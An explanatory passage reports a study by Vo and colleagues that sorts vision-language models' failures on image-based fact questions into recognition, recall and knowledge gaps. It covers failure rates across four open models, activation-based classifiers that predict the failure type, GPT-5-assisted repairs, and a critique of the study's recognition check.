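They applied the checks to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Result | Plants and animals | People, landmarks, logos and paintings |
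|---|---|---|
| Unknown subject | 6–26% | 9–23% |
| Known fact, not recalled from the image | 13–21% | 14–21% |
| Unknown fact | 51–64% | 37–38% |

Most failures came after the model had passed the recognition check, and better separation of confusable classes would not correct those. Success rates were low, at most 21% for plants and animals and 35% for the other subjects, partly because the researchers had removed every question that any of the models could answer without the image.

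Different failures also need different repairs. Vo and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations to predict the type of failure before the model answered. GPT-5 then supplied the subject's name, rewrote the question or added the missing fact. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points, but the gains also reflect GPT-5's knowledge. The classifiers could barely distinguish facts the model didn't know from facts it had failed to recall, scoring 53.5 where guessing would score about 50.

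The recognition check may also be too easy. It draws the three wrong names at random from the same general type, such as mammals. A model that confuses red foxes with grey foxes could still pass if it only had to tell a red fox from a whale, a bat and a horse. If it then gave the grey fox's habitat for a red fox, the checks could count the error as an unknown fact even though the model had confused the two species. Choosing the wrong names from the model's own confusable pairs would catch more of these cases.
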